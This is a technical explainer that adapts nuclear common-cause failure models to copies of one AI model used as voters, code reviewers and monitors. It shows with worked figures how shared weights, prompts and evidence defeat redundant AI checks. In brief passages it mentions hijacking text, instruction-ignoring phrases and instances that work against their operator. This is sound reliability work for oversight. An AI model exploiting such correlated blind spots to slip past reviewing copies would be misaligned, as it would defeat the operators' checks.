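# Common-cause failure models for AI instances that share the same weights

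## Redundancy, shared causes and AI instances

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail at the same time, or within a short period, because of one shared cause. For example, a plant owner installs three pumps so that the loss of one will not matter, but a single mistake disables all three. Since the 1970s, nuclear risk analysts have quantified such failures with a small family of models that separate a component's independent failures from those it shares with other components. Organisations that run several copies of one AI model and rely on the copies to outvote or correct one another face a similar problem, though it is less clear that the nuclear models fit it.

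Those models belong to probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst works out which combinations of smaller failures would bring a system down, gives each combination a probability, and adds them up. The usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top (say, no cooling water reaches the reactor) and the failures of single parts at the bottom. The levels are connected by gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything beneath it has failed, while an OR gate does so if anything beneath it has. In *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, Stott, Britton and colleagues trace the method to Bell Laboratories, whose engineers developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile's launch control system. The nuclear industry adopted it in the following decade.

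### The arithmetic of redundancy

Redundancy means having more components than the job needs. For example, a system might have three components, A, B and C, and work as long as any two of them work. Each component fails on 1% of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the component has to do its job. The system fails when A and B, A and C, or B and C fail together. If the failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, each pair fails together on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in ten thousand. The three pairs give a total of about three in ten thousand (the exact figure is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298). The system therefore fails on about 0.03% of demands, some thirty times less often than any one component, even though the components themselves are no more reliable.

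Now suppose that whenever one component fails, the other two fail with it. The group then fails on 1% of demands, as often as a single component would.

Real equipment falls in between. Jones (2025) says in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that common-cause failures typically make up a tenth of all failures. The table below keeps each component's failure rate at 1% and varies the share due to causes that disable the whole group at once.

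| Share of failures that hit every component | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| One tenth | 0.124% | 0.101% |
| One half | 0.507% | 0.500% |
| All | 1.000% | 1.000% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, three components fail about four times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding two more components hardly helps, because shared failures alone keep the failure probability at 0.1% or higher. An analyst who assumed independence for the group of five would underestimate that probability by a factor of a hundred. Jones concludes that when failures are rare and common causes are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually gains little.

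### Causes and coupling factors

In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. In one example, two sensors monitor a process plant for high pressure, and both take their reading through the same tap. Solids plug the tap, and neither sensor detects the rising pressure. The solids are the root cause and the common tap is the coupling factor. The sensors were not faulty, so better ones would not help, but a second tap might.

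According to Rausand, looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities between components in design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. When an analyst can name a shared cause, as with the tap, it gets its own box in the fault tree. But no one can list every way similar components might fail together, so common-cause models cover the rest. They use past failures to estimate how often other components fail when one does, without identifying the causes.

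Early attempts at this were crude. The 1975 US reactor safety study (WASH-1400) brought what it called "common mode" failures into the assessment of nuclear plants. Joel Yellin, a Rand Corporation critic quoted by Stott and colleagues, judged the validity of its procedure for setting the numbers "extremely weak". In the same year, Fleming proposed the beta factor, a single number for the share of a component's failure probability that comes from shared causes. Jones's one tenth is a beta factor of 0.1.

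A single parameter cannot distinguish a cause that disables two of four pumps from one that disables all four. Two extensions from the 1980s make that distinction. The multiple Greek letter model adds parameters for the chance that a shared failure spreads to more components, and the alpha-factor model uses the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute set out the procedures in a joint 1988 guide, NUREG/CR-4780, which NUREG/CR-5485 updated in 1998. The two models still predominate in plant assessments, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

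Common-cause failure models have been used outside the nuclear industry before. NASA's Constellation Program, the agency's former plan to return astronauts to the Moon, required its analysts to use alpha factors and to calculate them by the method of NUREG/CR-5485. Stott and colleagues objected that the generic values come from nuclear plants and depend on assumptions about how those plants test their standby equipment. The equations were easier to carry over than these values, because a spacecraft does not follow a power plant's monthly test schedule.

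### What an AI instance is

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that its developer sets by training. An instance is one running copy of the model. A provider loads the same weights onto many servers and handles many conversations at once, each with its own instance. Many instances now work as agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model that plans, acts and observes the result in a loop, with surrounding software that turns its output into actions and gives it access to tools.

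Instances of one model always share their weights. They often also share tools, the documents they search, the servers they run on, and a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company deploying the model writes for it. The company can vary these other features between instances, but it cannot vary the weights without using a different model.

Instances differ in their input, their context and the outcome of random sampling. The context is all the text an instance works from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) points out that instances have separate contexts and no shared memory. At each step, the weights turn the context into a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and the software normally samples one at random from these probabilities. Two instances with identical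 inputs can therefore give different answers, one right and one wrong.

Two pumps of the same design share every design flaw, but they differ in manufacturing, wear and installation, so one may survive what stops the other. AI instances with the same weights have no such differences, and every copy carries every flaw in those weights. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives this as one reason for caution: because Claude operates at scale, its errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct.

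### Where instances serve as backups

The simplest case is voting, in which several instances receive the same question and the system takes the majority answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses three agents and a voter, and applies a beta factor to the agents' failures. It does not assume that agents fail independently even when they are built on different models, since they typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. Voting also costs money. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a majority vote over many samples with one agent that has the same total thinking budget. The vote's weakness in that comparison is again shared failures, which more samples cannot reduce.

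A second common use is review, in which one instance writes code or a report and another checks it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, note that the reviewer is very often the same model as the writer with a different prompt. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) also uses a beta factor for this case. For example, suppose that every reviewer built on the writer's model misses the same 5% of faults, and that each independently misses a fifth of the rest. One reviewer then lets through 24% of faults, three let through 5.8%, and thirty let through 5%.

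Agents working in parallel are a less clear case. Anthropic's document describes one Claude instance directing others as subagents. If each subagent does a different part of the job, none is redundant, and one bad part may spoil the whole. Subagents act as backups only when several attempt the same part, or when a safety case relies on one noticing another's mistake. Reid and colleagues report that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, and it is easy to assume that work involving many agents has been checked by many agents.

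Shared evidence can also couple failures in these arrangements, and may do so more strongly than shared weights. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates groups of three reviewers that approve an action if two of them agree. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, the group approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time. Changing only the model labels reduced this to 96.8%, whereas giving the reviewers separate paths to the evidence reduced it to 6.72%. The researchers programmed the faults themselves, so the percentages reflect their assumptions and are weak evidence about any real model. The simulation does show how a group that looks diverse can still depend on one source of evidence.

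### Does sharing weights mean sharing every failure?

Copies of ordinary software tend to fail together. Two copies of a deterministic program, given the same input in the same state, produce the same output, so a second copy offers no protection against a bug. If AI instances behaved like that, their beta factor would be one and the bottom row of the table would apply.

Sampling complicates the matter. Imagine three models, each of which fails on 1% of demands overall, and run three instances of each with a majority vote:

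- The failures of model A all fall on 1% of demands, and on those it fails every time. The vote fails on 1% of demands.
- Model B has trouble with a tenth of demands, and on those it fails one time in ten. The vote fails on 0.28% of demands.
- Model C has the same 1% chance of failing on every demand. The vote fails on 0.03% of demands, exactly as if the instances were independent components.

In all three cases the instances share every weight, so sharing weights does not by itself determine the common-cause fraction. The fraction depends on how much a model's failures concentrate on particular demands, which researchers can measure.

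One large measurement lies near the model A end. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a preregistered evaluation of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were instances of mistral-small-24b, a mid-sized model from Mistral, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, then when one failed, the other also failed about 95% of the time. Some of this may be due to the first agent passing its errors to the second, rather than to a shared cause. But using a different model as the second agent weakened the association significantly, so the shared weights probably account for part of it. The 90% figure comes from one model on one family of tasks and may not hold for other models or other work.

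Nuclear analysts estimate the parameters of common-cause models from decades of recorded plant failures, but they have fewer recent events to work with. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year in the US database for 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year for 2017–2020. For digital control systems, whose redundant channels may run redundant software, the regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory only in fiscal year 2024 to explore whether operating experience could yield such parameters. AI instances have no comparable record, and one would soon be out of date because developers replace their models within months. However, a tester can put the same demand to the same weights thousands of times and count the failures, which nobody can do with a diesel generator in a real emergency. It is harder to choose demands that resemble the ones on which a failure would do damage.

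## Defining the failure, the demand and the group of instances

Before using any of these models, the analyst has to decide what counts as a failure, how many failures bring the system down, whether the instances face the same demand, and which instances a single cause could affect. A mistake in these choices can matter more than any later refinement of the model. For example, with the same weights, the chance of at least one failure can be 0.01% if a thousand instances all face one demand and 9.5% if they face a thousand different ones.

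### What counts as a failure

Suppose a company has three instances of one model review every change to its software. A reviewer might miss a security flaw, block a harmless change, or do something the company has forbidden, such as editing the code itself. Each of these failures has its own rate and perhaps its own causes, so a single "error rate" for the reviewer would be of little use. Plant analysts likewise treat a diesel generator's failure to start and its failure to keep running as different failure modes, each with its own common-cause groups.

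*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, an international standard for software engineering terms. A failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. A fault is a defect in the software, which may have no effect until an input triggers it. Under this definition of failure, someone has to specify the function and its limits before anyone can count failures. For a pump, that might mean a flow rate and a starting time. For a code reviewer, the company has to say which flaws matter and whether a vague warning is enough. It also needs a reliable way to grade the answers. A grader who misunderstands a demand will probably mark every instance wrong on it, which will look like a common-cause failure.

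When instances vote, it also matters whether they give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) puts each question to each model five times and compares all 25 pairings of answers from two models. It counts the pairings in which both answers are wrong and identical, and divides by the number in which at least one is wrong. For example, suppose the correct answer is A, one model answers B, B, C, A, A, and the other answers B, B, A, A, A. At least one answer is wrong in 19 pairings. Both are wrong in six of these (32%), but they are the same wrong answer in only four (21%).

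The right figure depends on what the system does when instances disagree. If it passes disagreements to a person, two different wrong answers cause a delay, while two identical ones may go through unnoticed. *More Agents, More Reliable?* counts any two failed agents out of three as a system failure and describes this as a conservative approximation. The approximation may not be very conservative. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on legal questions, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

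A definition can also be so narrow that it hides a shared cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that language models wrote for the same problems. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most of the failures came from the same reasoning mistake, which was to rely on general rules of thumb instead of examining the structure of the input. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder:7b, wrote 11 of the 34 programs. The programs do back one another up on inputs where only some of them fail, but an analyst who treated the 16 patterns as 16 independent causes would overestimate how well they would do so on new inputs.

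### How many failures bring the system down

A success rule specifies how many components must work for the system to work, and so determines whether correlation between failures does harm. According to Zio's risk analysis lecture slides, *Dependent Failures*, an analyst who ignores dependence will overestimate the system's reliability if it fails only when several components fail together, and underestimate it if any one failure is enough.

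The second case is common with AI. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances that handle confidential records, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking one on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one leak that day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is 0.01%. The average number of leaks is 0.1 a day either way.

| Share of failures that hit every instance | At least one fails | All 1,000 fail | Average number of failures |
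|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | practically 0% | 0.1 |
| One tenth | 8.6% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| One half | 4.9% | 0.005% | 0.1 |
| All | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

If the instances fail independently, the company has a leak about every ten days, nearly always from only one instance. If failures are fully shared, all 1,000 instances leak at once, about every 27 years.

Whether shared or independent failures are worse depends on how the damage grows with the number of leaks. If each leak does the same damage, the expected damage is equal. If the first leak does all the damage, for example because every instance holds the same password, the company is better off with shared failures. If the company can deal with one leak but a thousand would overwhelm it, shared failures are worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) addresses this last case. A bad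 model update, or a piece of malicious text that hijacks any agent that reads it, affects every agent built on the model. Adding agents does not reduce that risk the way adding unrelated investments reduces a portfolio's risk.

Both effects can occur in one system. Suppose each of the three code reviewers misses 10% of security flaws and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes, and any one of them can block a change. A flaw gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time if they fail independently and 10% of the time if they always fail together. A harmless change is blocked if any one of them objects, which happens 14.3% of the time with independent failures and 5% with shared ones. The group with shared failures therefore lets through a hundred times as many flaws but blocks only about a third as many harmless changes. Programmers would have less to complain about,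 so a company that judged the reviewers by complaints would get the wrong impression of how well they catch flaws.

The success rule must also be one that the system can carry out. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, the best single model 90.5% of the time, and a majority vote only 84.3% of the time. Counting the system as successful whenever at least one model is right gives a failure rate of 1.6%, but the system would need some way to recognise the right answer. When the task is to write a program, a test that the program must pass may provide one. A legal question may have no such test, and if the system relies on a majority vote, its failure rate is 15.7%. These were different models, so the figures are weak evidence about copies of one model, but the gap between the two rules would arise there as well.

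### The same demand or different ones

The bottom row of the table above requires the instances to receive the same demand as well as share the same weights. Suppose a model always fails on one demand in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. If 1,000 instances receive the same randomly drawn demand, they all fail or all succeed, and the chance that at least one fails is 0.01%. If each instance receives its own demand, drawn independently at random, that chance rises to 9.5%. A correlation measured by giving several instances the same demand therefore applies to voting, but it does not apply directly to a fleet in which every instance serves a different customer.

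In real fleets, the demands on different instances are usually partly correlated. Many customers may ask about the same news story on the same day, and an attacker who finds a text that works on one instance can send it to all of them. The analyst has to judge how strong this correlation is, which depends on the customers and attackers rather than the model.

For instances with different demands, the analyst also needs a time window within which failures count as one event. If 1,000 instances each handle one demand an hour and the model fails on one in 10,000, the company can expect ten failures in 100 hours. All ten may come from the same fault in the weights, even if no two happen in the same hour. When nuclear analysts model the loss of a support system such as cooling water, they count failures of redundant parts within the same 24 hours. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission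 (NRC) accepted wider gaps when they searched the records for failures that affected two reactors at one site. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* treats blocked water strainers on 24 March and 21 April 2011 as one event. For AI instances, a sensible window is the time the operator needs to notice a fault and correct or withdraw the model, since the fault can keep causing failures until then.

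Writing and reviewing are formally different demands, but a shared weakness can affect both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one model builds, defends and tests. It argues that these stages protect the software only if they tend to fail in different places, and that one model is likely to have the same blind spots in all three roles. A model that does not think of an attack while writing code may not look for it while testing. The analyst should therefore treat writing and review as a single demand on the whole chain, which fails if the writer introduces a flaw and the reviewer misses it.

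A chain of agents can also fail because one passes its error to the next. Zio calls this a cascading failure, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, and contrasts it with the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which was a common cause. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

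To tell the two apart, a tester can replace the first agent's output with a correct input to the second agent. If the second agent still fails, the cause lies in something the agents share. If it succeeds, the error was passed on, and the fault tree should include the chance that the second agent fails after receiving a bad input. Shared weights may also increase this chance, because an agent is less likely to notice a mistake that it would have made itself. Even agents with different models and independent shocks can carry a common risk if they respond to one another and the strength of that response varies with their environment, as a proof in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows.

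### Drawing the common-cause group

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the current handbook for the agency's analysts, defines a common-cause group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause or causes. These components are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The US standard for plant risk assessments requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance, but the handbook notes that there is no guidance on how to weigh these factors. In practice, analysts mostly group redundant components within one system, partly because the failure data come in that form.

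All of these factors have counterparts in the software reviewers. The reviewers' weights and prompt correspond to design, the documents they search to environment, and model updates to maintenance.

| Coupling factor | A cause it could spread | Instances within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model does not recognise one type of security flaw | Every instance of the model, at any company |
| Prompt | An instruction leaves unclear which warnings to report | Every instance with that prompt |
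| Retrieved documents | A page in the security guide is out of date | Instances that look up the page |
| Tools | A code scanner crashes and returns an empty report | Instances that use the scanner |
| Serving hardware | A faulty processor corrupts calculations | Instances on that server |
| Simultaneous updates | A new version follows instructions less closely | Instances that switch at the same time |
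| Identical inputs | A comment in the code wrongly states that it is safe | Instances that review the same change |

A fault in the weights can affect the largest group of instances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can affect every application that depends on it, in sectors as different as healthcare and finance. An update can affect almost as many instances, and it acts faster. Plants routinely stagger modifications to redundant equipment so that one bad change does not disable all of it. A company can do the same by moving one reviewer at a time to a new model version, if the model's supplier lets it choose when to switch.

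*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) offers another way to check such a list. It sorts fifteen failure modes into three groups: reasoning failures, which occur inside the model even when the prompt is correct; failures of input and context; and failures of the surrounding system and its operation. An analyst who has listed only weights and prompts has probably neglected the third group.

The NRC's working rule is to put redundant components in the same group if the analyst uses the same failure data for them. The usual models assume that every member of a group has the same total failure probability, Q_t, so an emergency diesel generator and a backup of a very different design normally go in separate groups. The handbook acknowledges that separating them underestimates the risk, since the same staff may maintain both. For AI instances the error could be far larger. Suppose one of three AI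 reviewers has a prompt that makes it more cautious than the other two. Its failure rate differs, so the rule would put it in a separate group even though all three have the same weights. The analyst should keep it grouped with the others, and either accept an approximate common rate or choose a model that allows unequal rates.

One instance can belong to several groups, as can a component of plant software. For example, three AI reviewers may share weights while only two of them share a server. When groups overlap, the same shared failure can be counted several times. At one nuclear site with two reactors, the NRC found seven overlapping groups for five diesel generators in each reactor's model, and recommended replacing them with a single group per model.

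Counting the same joint failures in more than one group can produce an impossible result. Suppose two reviewers each fail on 1% of demands, and tests show that both fail on 0.6%. The analyst sets the beta factor at 0.6. Because the reviewers share weights, a prompt and a server, the analyst creates three groups and uses 0.6 for each. The calculated chance that both fail is then about 1.8%, which is impossible because neither reviewer fails on more than 1% of demands. The measured 0.6% already included all three causes, so the analyst should have divided it among them, perhaps 0.4% for the weights, 0.15% for the prompt and 0.05% for the server. If the company then moved one reviewer to another server, the analyst could subtract the 0.05% and keep the other two figures.

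Models should also assume weaker coupling for wider groups. The NRC's staff found that only ten of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021 affected similar components at two reactors on one site. They now multiply the relevant parameters by 0.1 when a group spans two reactors, which reduces the estimated chance that four diesel generators fail together from 4.6 in 100,000 to 4.6 in a million. This factor should not be applied to AI instances at two companies, because their weights are identical. Any reduction would have to come from differences in their prompts, tools and demands.

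### Which causes to model explicitly

Analysts model a shared cause explicitly by giving it its own event in the fault tree, as with the plugged tap. They cover the remaining shared causes with a parametric model such as the beta factor. Zio gives an example of leaving out a known shared cause. If fourteen redundant components each fail 20% of the time and are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 1.6 in ten billion. But if they all depend on one power supply that fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the system's failure probability is at least 1 in 100,000, about 60,000 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

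A parametric model can also include a power supply implicitly. The NRC handbook describes relief valves that share a power supply that is missing from the fault tree. The common-cause event for the valves can approximately cover the supply's failure, but an analyst studying a fault in the supply should add it to the tree. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) gives the mathematical reason. Once the model includes every source of dependence, the remaining failures are independent within each combination of states of the shared components. The analyst calculates the system's failure probability with the supply working and with it broken, then weights the two results by how often each state occurs.

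Servers, search tools, document stores and the program that counts the votes (the voter) fit this treatment well, because each can break down and an operator can record how often it does. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore gives the voter its own term. If three independent agents produce a wrong majority on 0.03% of demands and the voter fails on 0.1%, the system fails on about 0.13%, and adding agents cannot bring that rate below 0.1%.

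There is a good argument for giving the weights their own event, because every instance is known to share them and leaving them out would be as serious as leaving out the power supply. But the event is harder to define than a power supply failure. A power supply is either working or broken, while the same weights produce right answers on most demands and wrong ones on others, so an operator cannot observe a state called "the weights fail". The event would have to be something like "the model gets this demand wrong", and on many demands the model is wrong only some of the time.

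Model B from the previous section shows the difficulty. It fails one time in ten on a tenth of demands, so each instance fails on 1% of all demands and a majority vote of three fails on 0.28%. An analyst who adds an event called "weights fail", with a probability of 1%, that makes all three instances fail will get 1%, more than three times too high. An analyst who models the server and tools explicitly and assumes that everything else is independent will get 0.03%, about nine times too low. The explicit approach works only if the event is "a difficult demand", with a probability of 10%, after which each instance fails independently one time in ten. This gives the correct 0.28%, but the analyst must know which demands are difficult and how often the model fails on them.

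Engineers can often find such conditions in ordinary equipment by examining its components. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that neural networks do not lend themselves to component-by-component analysis, despite research into their internal workings. It compares modelling AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, although this goes too far for an instance whose weights stay fixed between updates. Analysts currently cannot divide a model's weights into parts and give each part a failure probability, so the figures have to come from tests of the whole model. The same tests would supply the parameters of a beta-factor model, so including an event for the weights as a whole adds no information.

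A mixed approach seems best. A weakness that testers have found, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions, should be treated as its own event, with a probability equal to how often the phrase is likely to appear. The parametric model should cover the weaknesses nobody has identified. Weights that lead instances to work against their operator are a further problem, because the resulting failures may not occur at random.

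The analyst must remove from the parametric model's data any failures whose cause is modelled explicitly. Suppose that two reviewers fail together on 0.6% of demands in a test, and that crashes of the code scanner caused two thirds of these failures. If the analyst adds the scanner to the fault tree at 0.4% but leaves the parametric model at 0.6%, the total is 1.0% instead of 0.6%. It is just as easy to leave out a shared cause. Many tests run with working tools and saved copies of documents, so the measured correlation includes no tool failures. An analyst who assumes that it covers every shared cause will omit the scanner from the calculation.

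Plant analysts often begin with a rough calculation to find out which groups deserve this much attention. The usual method, as Zio describes it, is to give each group a single event that disables all its members, use a beta factor of 0.1, and drop the groups that contribute little to the result. That value is too low for instances of one model that face the same demand, given that Bhardwaj and colleagues found that both agents failed in 90% of the missions in which either did. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which several language models must approve an action. It treats the correlation between the models' failures as potentially high if they share a family, a prompt template or a collection of documents, unless test data justify a lower figure. A beta factor of 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a voting group. The cautious starting point is 0 for a fleet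 in which one failure is enough to do harm, because a value of 1 would reduce the estimated chance of a leak among the 1,000 instances from 9.5% to 0.01%.

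## Writing down the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models

The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter (MGL) and alpha-factor models differ in how much detail they include about shared failures. To compare them, suppose each of the three code reviewers from the previous section gives a wrong verdict on 1% of changes (Q_t = 0.01), and the majority decides.

### The basic-parameter form

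All three models start from the basic-parameter model, which assigns a separate probability to each possible set of failures. Q_k is the probability that a specific set of k components fails from a cause that affects those k and no others. In the example, Q_1 is the probability that instance A fails from a cause that affects only A, Q_2 is the probability that a shared cause makes A and B fail but not C, and Q_3 is the probability that a shared cause makes all three fail.

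Instance A can fail alone, with B, with C, or with both. Its total failure probability is therefore:

Q_t = Q_1 + 2Q_2 + Q_3

In a group of two, Q_t = Q_1 + Q_2. In a group of four, Q_t = Q_1 + 3Q_2 + 3Q_3 + Q_4, since A has three possible partners and there are three ways to pick two of them. For a group of m components, the coefficient of Q_k is the number of ways to choose k − 1 partners from the other m − 1.

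The probability that the whole system fails depends on how many failures it can tolerate.

| Group | System fails when | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two | both fail | Q_1² + Q_2 |
| Three | two or more fail | 3Q_1² + 3Q_2 + Q_3 |
| Three | all three fail | Q_1³ + 3Q_1Q_2 + Q_3 |
| Four | two or more fail | 6Q_1² + 6Q_2 + 4Q_3 + Q_4 |
| Four | all four fail | Q_1⁴ + 6Q_1²Q_2 + 3Q_2² + 4Q_1Q_3 + Q_4 |

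The second row applies to the majority vote in the example. Two instances can fail independently in three ways, a shared cause can hit any of three pairs, and a shared cause can hit all three instances. The formulas leave out cases where two separate shared causes hit the same instance, because these are very rare when the probabilities are small.

These formulas require values for Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3. Each of the three models derives them from Q_t and a few ratios.

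### The beta-factor model

In the beta-factor model, an instance fails either alone or together with the entire group. A fraction β of each instance's failure probability is shared, so Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t and Q_m = βQ_t for a group of m. For a group of three with Q_t = 0.01 and β = 0.1, Q_1 is 0.009 and Q_3 is 0.001. The majority vote then fails with probability 3 × 0.009² + 0.001 ≈ 0.00124, the 0.124% in the first section's table.

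For a pair, β is also approximately the chance that the second instance fails given that the first has. The first fails with probability Q_t, and a shared cause makes both fail with probability βQ_t. Dividing the second probability by the first gives β. This leaves out the chance that the second instance fails by coincidence, which adds (1 − β)²Q_t. In the example, that raises the chance only from 0.1 to 0.108, but the addition becomes significant when instances fail often.

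Rausand points out that in the beta-factor model, lowering β while holding Q_t fixed raises each instance's independent failure probability, Q_1. Suppose the company improves the reviewers' prompt and β falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the analyst leaves Q_t at 0.01, Q_1 rises from 0.005 to 0.009. But if the better prompt only removed shared failures, Q_1 should have stayed at 0.005 and Q_t should have fallen to about 0.0056. The vote would then fail on 0.063% of changes, about half the 0.124% that the formula gives with the old Q_t. An alternative called the C-factor model avoids this problem by expressing shared failures as a multiple of the independent ones. Here the multiple falls from 1 to 0.11 and Q_1 stays the same.

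With AI instances, a lower β can mean that shared failures have become independent ones. A company might make its reviewers' sampling more random, so that they no longer all fail on the same changes but each still gives a wrong verdict 1% of the time. An analyst can't tell from β alone whether shared failures have become independent or been eliminated, and should measure Q_t again after any change to the prompt or settings.

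### The multiple Greek letter model

The MGL model keeps β and adds a parameter for each further component that a shared failure might reach. The NRC handbook defines the parameters for a group of three as follows:

- β is the probability that at least one other component shares the cause of a failure, given that a specific component has failed.
- γ is the probability that both of the others share it, given that at least one does.

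A group of four needs a third parameter, δ, for the chance that a failure shared by at least three components reaches the fourth.

If β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, then out of 1,000 failures of instance A, 900 involve A alone, 50 involve all three instances, 25 involve only A and B, and 25 involve only A and C. The formula Q_2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q_t includes the ½ because A's two-instance failures are split equally between its two possible partners. With Q_t = 0.01, the example has Q_1 = 0.009, Q_2 = 0.00025 and Q_3 = βγQ_t = 0.0005.

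The majority vote fails with probability 3 × 0.009² + 3 × 0.00025 + 0.0005 = 0.000243 + 0.00075 + 0.0005 = 0.00149, or about 0.15%. Half of this comes from failures shared by exactly two instances, which the beta-factor model leaves out.

The beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure hits all three instances. This makes it the cautious choice if the system fails only when all three instances fail, in which case it gives a failure probability of 0.10% and the MGL model gives 0.05%. It is not the cautious choice for a majority vote, because two wrong verdicts are enough to make the vote wrong, and a given amount of sharing can produce more bad pairs than bad triples. The shared part of the vote's failure probability is βQ_t(1.5 − 0.5γ), which is lowest when γ is 1, as the beta-factor model assumes. If shared failures only ever hit two instances (γ = 0), the shared part is 50% larger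 than the beta-factor model gives.

The value of β also depends on the size of the group. In the example, the chance that B shares a given failure of A is 0.075, because A shares some of its failures only with C. For any group of three, the β for a pair is β(1 + γ)/2. A tester who measures β on pairs and applies it to a group of three will therefore underestimate β unless γ is 1.

### The alpha-factor model

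Alpha factors describe failure events, whereas β and γ describe what happens to one component. An event here is a demand on which at least one member of the group fails. If exactly k members fail in n_k events, α_k is n_k divided by the total number of events.

Suppose the company has all three reviewers check a million software changes. With the Q values above, it can expect one instance alone to fail on about 27,000 changes (3Q_1), and a shared cause to make two fail on 750 (3Q_2) and all three fail on 500 (Q_3). Ignoring independent failures that happen to coincide, there are 28,250 events, so α_1 is 0.956, α_2 is 0.027 and α_3 is 0.018.

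Now suppose the company can't afford to check every verdict. For each change, an auditor picks one reviewer at random and looks at the other two only if that reviewer was wrong. The auditor will find a third of the single failures (9,000), two thirds of the pairs (500) and all of the triples (500). The factors become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, although the instances have not changed.

Nuclear analysts know this as the difference between non-staggered and staggered testing. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) describes how it arises. In non-staggered testing, engineers test the whole group together. In staggered testing, they test one component at a time and test the others immediately only if it fails. Over a cycle of three staggered tests, a cause that would disable one specific component can be detected in one test, a cause that would disable a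 specific pair in two, and a cause that would disable all three components in any of the three. Staggered tests therefore reveal proportionally more shared failures, and the formulas have to correct for this.

Every entry in the table is a multiple of Q_t. For a group of m instances, α_t is the sum of the first m terms of α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4.

| Group | Probability | MGL | Alpha, staggered | Alpha, non-staggered |
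|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Q_1 | 1 − β | α_1 | α_1/α_t |
| | Q_2 | β | α_2 | 2α_2/α_t |
| Three | Q_1 | 1 − β | α_1 | α_1/α_t |
| | Q_2 | β(1 − γ)/2 | α_2/2 | α_2/α_t |
| | Q_3 | βγ | α_3 | 3α_3/α_t |
| Four | Q_1 | 1 − β | α_1 | α_1/α_t |
| | Q_2 | β(1 − γ)/3 | α_2/3 | 2α_2/(3α_t) |
| | Q_3 | βγ(1 − δ)/3 | α_3/3 | α_3/α_t |
| | Q_4 | βγδ | α_4 | 4α_4/α_t |

The MGL and alpha-factor models contain the same information, so either set of parameters converts into the other.

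| Group | From staggered alpha factors | From non-staggered alpha factors |
|---|---|---|
| Two | β = α_2 | β = 2α_2/α_t |
| Three | β = α_2 + α_3 | β = (2α_2 + 3α_3)/α_t |
| | γ = α_3/(α_2 + α_3) | γ = 3α_3/(2α_2 + 3α_3) |
| Four | β = α_2 + α_3 + α_4 | β = (2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4)/α_t |
| | γ = (α_3 + α_4)/(α_2 + α_3 + α_4) | γ = (3α_3 + 4α_4)/(2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4) |
| | δ = α_4/(α_3 + α_4) | δ = 4α_4/(3α_3 + 4α_4) |

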